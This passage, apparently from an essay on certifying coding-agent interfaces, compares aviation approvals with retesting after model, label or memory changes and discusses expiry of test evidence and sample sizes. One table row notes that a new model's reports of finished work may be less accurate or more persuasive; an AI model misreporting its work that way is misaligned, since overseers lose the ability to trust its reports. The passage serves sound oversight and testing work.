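Airliners change slowly enough for an approval to last, but a coding agent may have a new model, a new default mode and a reworded button within weeks of its test. Each of these changes affects a different part of the test result.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New label, shortcut or default mode | Questions about permission |
| New way of summarising long conversations | Questions about instructions |
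| New model | Questions about finished work, since its reports may be more or less accurate, or more persuasive |
| New kind of customer | Everything, with people from that group |

Repeating the full test for every update would be impractical. The company could limit the work by using something like aviation's statement of similarity to argue that an unchanged part of the interface needs no new trial. The FAA advises caution with such arguments, because two features that each passed on a different aircraft may be incompatible in the same cockpit, and changing one may mean changing others to keep them consistent. A harness could have the same problem if an update left the permission label unchanged but added a second way to save rules. The old test result for the label would then no longer apply.

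Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next, even without a declared update, so it is no longer the same system that was tested. After three months with one user, it may have stored preferences and shortcuts that no test participant saw. The researchers suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person or body responsible for what remains uncertain. When a result expires, a company could test again using agents that have built up a few months of memory instead of fresh ones.

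The company should include the old version in each new test. Suppose nine of 40 people were confident and wrong about permission in the last test, and four of 40 make the same mistake with the new label. With groups this small, a difference of five people could easily be chance. The second group may also have been more experienced, or have used a rival product with a similar label in the meantime. Randomly assigning people to the old and new labels in the same week would keep such differences from systematically favoring one label, and testing a few hundred people would greatly reduce the effect of chance.
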